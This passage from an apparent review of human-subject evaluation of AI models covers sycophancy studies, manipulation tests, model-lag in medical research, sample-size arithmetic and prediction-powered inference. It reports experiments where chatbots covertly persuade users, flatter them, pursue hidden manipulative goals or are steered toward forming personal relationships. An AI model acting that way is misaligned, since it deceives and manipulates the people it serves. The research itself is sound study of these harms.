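A longer study doesn't necessarily find a larger effect. In the deactivation experiment, the difference in socialising grew from day to day, but weekly surveys in the persuasion experiment showed no clear growth. The persuasion experiment covered only one issue, basic income, and its covert instruction was deliberately restrained. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully might have more influence, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, users rated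 the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

### Connecting a model's behaviour to its effects

Researchers can test how a chatbot's behaviour affects users by changing that behaviour and following the people who experience it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, in which some discussed personal problems with a chatbot that consistently affirmed their views and others with a neutral one. Those who used the affirming chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. In a separate test, 54.6% of 500 people preferred the affirming chatbot to a neutral one and a challenging one. A ranking based on votes could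 therefore reward the behaviour that made people less satisfied.

A behaviour's effect on users may not increase steadily with its strength. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly Llama-3.1-70B tried to form a personal relationship with its users. Over four weeks with 2,028 UK adults, attachment to the chatbot was highest at a moderate setting and lower at the strongest one. A benchmark that treated more of this behaviour as always worse would wrongly rank the strongest setting as worse for attachment than the moderate one. The choice of outcome also matters, because the behaviour had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health.

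How often a model shows a behaviour sometimes barely predicts the behaviour's effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. In conversations about public policy, a model judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they had only given it a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or led them to act. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, though Gemini may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

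To validate a score like ImpactBench's, researchers could choose models that differ widely on one measure, randomly assign people to use them for several weeks, and fit a line:

average change in a model's users = a + b × the model's score

If b is clearly different from zero, and the line also predicts results for models left out of the fit, testers would have some grounds for using the score in place of a long study. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models designed around users' well-being, similarly recommends that developers first evaluate models with follow-up surveys days or weeks later, and train on the answers only once someone has validated them.

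Comparing models with each other would miss any effect that they all share. If people become lonelier because a chatbot's good answers save them from asking a friend, every competent model might have the same effect, so comparing the models' scores wouldn't show it. Detecting it requires comparing chatbot users with people who aren't using one.

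## Whether studies with people can keep pace with new models

A company can run a benchmark on a new model within hours. A study that follows people for weeks also takes months to prepare and publish, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The three models in the Oxford trial were already out of date when its results appeared. Decisions about current models would usually be based on evidence about older ones if they had to wait for studies with people.

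Such studies are also hard to repeat. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had measured how access to a model changes people's performance. One said that reviewers ask for results on other models, but a study with people is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run". Another said that a model began refusing more requests while the team was planning its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

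The people willing to take part in studies can change too. In August 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models, began a new trial of how AI affects software developers' speed (METR, 2026). More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers benefit most from AI, the trial would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it considers the new data unreliable.

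### The age of the models in medical research

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the delay in medicine. They searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for work on language models from January 2023 to June 2026, and analysed 11,628 records. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Most of the 296 were observational studies, and randomised controlled trials made up 0.7% of all records. The records include reviews and commentaries, so the shares among tests of models are somewhat higher.

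For each paper that named a model in its title or abstract, they calculated

lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the newest release among the model families named

Suppose a paper from the second quarter of 2026 names two model families, one last updated in mid-2024 and the other in the third quarter of 2025. Its lag is three quarters, counted from the more recent update. Across the 5,775 papers with a usable date, the average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

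Some of this rise was inevitable, because a model that is no longer updated gets a quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the average lag would have reached 10.9 quarters. Their move to newer models offset about 56% of the ageing.

Randomised trials tested models a median 4.6 quarters older than those in other empirical studies, after adjustment for publication date. The difference in averages was 1.6 quarters, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

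Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap more to the choice of model than to the time trials take. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among papers on families still receiving updates, randomised trials lagged no further behind than other studies.

That last comparison includes only 22 randomised trials, and the method can't separate the two explanations. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and came out in 2025 counts as a trial of a discontinued model, even though the model was current when the researchers chose it. For model families still receiving updates, the method measures the lag from the latest release before publication, whichever version the participants used. A slow trial of an early GPT-4 therefore gets the same lag as a quick test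 of a late one. The method also groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, so a trial that doesn't give the version may appear to have tested an older model than it did. Only half of the randomised trials that named a model identified it precisely.

Outdated models are common in other kinds of research too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields including law, coding and education. The models in the median paper scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model available at the time of testing. However, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates, and the gap was only 3.52 points among papers that stated theirs.

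Faster peer review would remove only part of the delay. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 545 journal articles and found that the newest model in each was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. Publication took another 137 days. At submission, the models in evaluations with human judges were not significantly older than those in automated evaluations, but only 60 evaluations relied on human judges. Those judges also mostly worked as annotators, so the comparison provides little evidence about studies with participants.

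An old result can still be a correct measurement of the model that was tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends separating these historical measurements from claims about what models can do now. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

### How many people a small difference needs

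New models often improve on old ones by a few percentage points, and a study needs many participants to detect that. Suppose 43% of people choose the right medical care without a chatbot, about the rate in the Oxford trial, and a new model would raise this to 48%. The number of independent responses needed in each group is approximately

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The constant 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. For a rise from 43% to 48%,

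n = 15.7 × 0.455 × 0.545 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Because d is squared, detecting half the difference takes four times as many responses.

| Independent responses per group | Smallest rise from 43% that the study would probably detect |
|---|---|
| 55 | 27 points |
| 600 | 8 points |
| 1,560 | 5 points |
| 39,000 | 1 point |

The first row corresponds to the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, assuming it split its 110 participants into two equal groups. The second row corresponds to the Oxford trial, but slightly overstates its effective sample size, because participants could give two responses each. If one person's two responses have a correlation of 0.2, then 600 responses from 300 people are equivalent to only 500 independent ones (600 / 1.2).

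For short online tasks, paying participants is not the main obstacle. At the Oxford trial's rate of £2.25 each, paying 3,120 people would cost about £7,000 before fees. The expense grows quickly when participants need scarce skills or the task takes weeks.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. Models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, which raised concerns that they could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on practical tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google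 and OpenAI. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The trial refuted these predictions of how many novices would succeed. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, so the true success rate with models was probably below about 13%. The trial is much weaker evidence against the prediction that models would roughly double the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling. By the formula above, a study would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance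 of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Models may have helped in smaller ways. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

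The trial therefore showed that a model could answer expert questions very well on written tests while few of the novices who used it completed the work. Some of the difficulty was physical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also have been unable to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

The 2025 trial is not enough to show that novices will fail with later models. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the trial is weak evidence even about those two. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, a newer model's higher score on a written test is still not enough to show that novices will succeed with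 it.

### Participants with the weaknesses of annotators

Studies with participants can have many of the same faults as crowd-made labels. They often recruit from the same paid online panels, where some people may paste in a chatbot's answers. Participants who act out an illness or a shopping problem have little at stake, much like annotators who judge a reply to somebody else's question. Some samples are also tiny. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study with five participants, all co-authors of the paper. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) called existing trials of people using AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled".

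In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025) recruited 82 current and former postgraduates. Each chose a research task in their own field, such as a literature review, and worked on it for 20 minutes with DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok-3 or Gemini 2.5. They then rated the model from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including accuracy, depth and speed. Five evaluators tested each model in each language and type of task.

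Five people are too few to compare models within one of these conditions. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of five has a margin of error of about one point, while the models' overall averages ranged only from 3.91 to 4.30. The overall averages are more reliable because they combine 604 sessions, or about 150 per model. Grok-3's lead of 0.21 points may be real, but the 0.01-point gap between Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 is negligible.

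The tasks suited the participants' own backgrounds, which is an advantage over asking people to act out an illness. But the scores came only from the participants' ratings, so they don't show whether a literature review was accurate. The researchers also removed people whose ratings of a model correlated below 0.4 with other people's. As in DICES, this filter can remove careful people along with careless ones, and it makes the ratings look more consistent than they were.

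Guo and colleagues also asked ten models to judge the recorded sessions. The best, GPT-5.2, matched the participants' ratings 51.5% of the time when the choices were low, medium and high, compared with 33% for guessing. They conclude that human evaluation is still necessary, but they give no figure for how often two participants' ratings matched.

### Reports from everyday use

Researchers can avoid acted tasks by studying what people already do with a chatbot. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for this in *MonitrLLM*. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user describes what they wanted and how it went, rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and shares a link to the full text. In a two-week pilot, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them.

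Average satisfaction was 4.19, but the students' comments and ratings indicated that 23.1% of the conversations had failed to meet their goal. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 and wrote that about 10% of the information was inaccurate. Without that comment, neither the rating nor the conversation would have revealed the problem.

Conversations in which the student sent at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. Ojewale and colleagues interpret follow-ups as a sign of difficulty, which is plausible because people write again when the first answer is poor. The difference doesn't show that longer conversations cause failure, since harder tasks probably also need more messages.

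The students chose which conversations to report, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, so 23.1% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations to measure how the reported ones differ. Students could report only the errors they noticed. The pilot had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the students would have done better without it.

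The design is still useful for keeping up with new models because the extension can stay in place while the chatbot changes. Each report also concerns a task the user actually had. Researchers could use the reports to find recurring problems, then design a controlled study to measure the important ones.

### Staged tests and reusable protocols

Finding a fault takes far fewer people than measuring how often it occurs. If a fault affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of 15 participants encounters it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. A developer could therefore test in stages:

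1. Run automated tests and reject models that clearly fail.
2. Watch a small group of people use the remaining models, and fix the faults that appear.
3. Run a large trial only if a decision depends on the size of the effect.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) supports something like the second stage. After a trial of its procedure with volunteers, it recommends describing how AI changes what people do instead of testing for a yes-or-no answer. This is sensible for small studies, but a regulator can't learn from a description of a few people whether a model doubles the success rate. Small pilots can also mislead. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests but still greatly overestimated how many people would finish.

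Companies could run some large trials cheaply by choosing at random who receives a new product first. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues points out that many companies already release products in phases because they can't serve everyone at once. A trial like this would compare the new product with the old one under ordinary conditions. The company would have to cooperate, though, and someone would still have to measure what happened to users, since click records don't show whether they got the right medical care.

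Another way to save time is to write the study once and rerun it on each model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend designing trials so that the model can be replaced while the tasks, recruitment rules, training and scoring stay the same. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also proposed shared libraries of tasks, and fixed versions of models that stay available throughout a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for making such trials more consistent and repeatable.

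A reusable protocol saves planning time, but every run still needs new participants, including a new control group. Suppose 43% of a control group chose correctly in 2024 and 50% of people using a new model do so in 2026. Some of the seven-point difference might come from people knowing more about the illness or being better at searching the web. A control group recruited in 2026 would account for those changes. Testing an older model alongside the new one would also help, if its developer still provides it.

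### Correcting automated scores with a small human sample

Researchers can reduce the number of human judgments they need by combining them with automated scores. In prediction-powered inference, an automated method scores a large set of items, and people also score a small random sample. The difference between the two kinds of score on that sample corrects the automated average. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the estimate as

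θ̂ = (λ/U) × Σ g(unlabelled items) + (1/L) × Σ [Z − λ × g(labelled items)]

Here g is the automated score, Z is the human score, L is the number of items that people scored, and U is the number that only the automated method scored. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the automated scores. If λ is 0, the estimate is the average human score.

Suppose a model judge approves 80% of 10,000 replies. On another 200 replies from the same source, it approves 82% while people approve 70%. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 80 + (70 − 82), or 68%. With λ = 0.5, it is 40 + (70 − 41), or 69%.

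The judge can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because the human sample measures the bias. A judge that is right on average but agrees poorly with people on individual items saves little work. When the automated set is much larger than the human one and λ is close to its best value,

share of human scores saved ≈ r²

where r is the correlation between human and automated scores. When a tester compares two models, r is the correlation between the differences in their scores. A correlation of 0.9 saves about 81% of the human work, but 0.5 saves only 25%.

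Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of machine translations. A model judge used alone produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it nearly 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human judgments alone. They did not test other tasks, where the savings could be very different.

The savings in human judgments may be small for chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot replies 68.34% of the time. If there were no ties and each side won half of the comparisons, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of about 13%. The five judges of personalised replies had correlations with people of 0.11 to 0.38, which would mean savings of 1% to 14%.

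The method depends on several assumptions:

- **Random sampling.** The items that people score must come from the same population as the rest. If they score only the easy replies, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume that earlier results don't influence which items or models testers compare next, though some newer ones relax this.
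- **A large enough human sample.** Testers usually have to estimate the best λ from the same human scores. Gao and colleagues found that with small samples, the standard test can report differences that don't exist too often. They recommend a permutation test instead, which has its own assumptions about the shape of the data.
- **The right human measurement.** The correction moves the estimate towards whatever the people recorded. If they are annotators who miss confident factual errors, the corrected score will miss those errors too.

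A tester can't safely reuse an old model's correction for a new model, because the judge might score the new model's style higher. Each new model therefore needs its own sample of human ratings, though perhaps a smaller one.

In a study with participants, Z would be a person's result on a task and g could be a simulated user's result on the same task. The Oxford trial's simulated users were almost useless for predicting which conditions people would find hard to name, so they would have done little to reduce the amount of human data needed. ChatBench's trained simulated user correlated with people's accuracy at 0.63 and 0.65, which would suggest a reduction of about 40%. But those correlations were between averages for each question. Individual answers are harder to predict, so the real reduction would be smaller.
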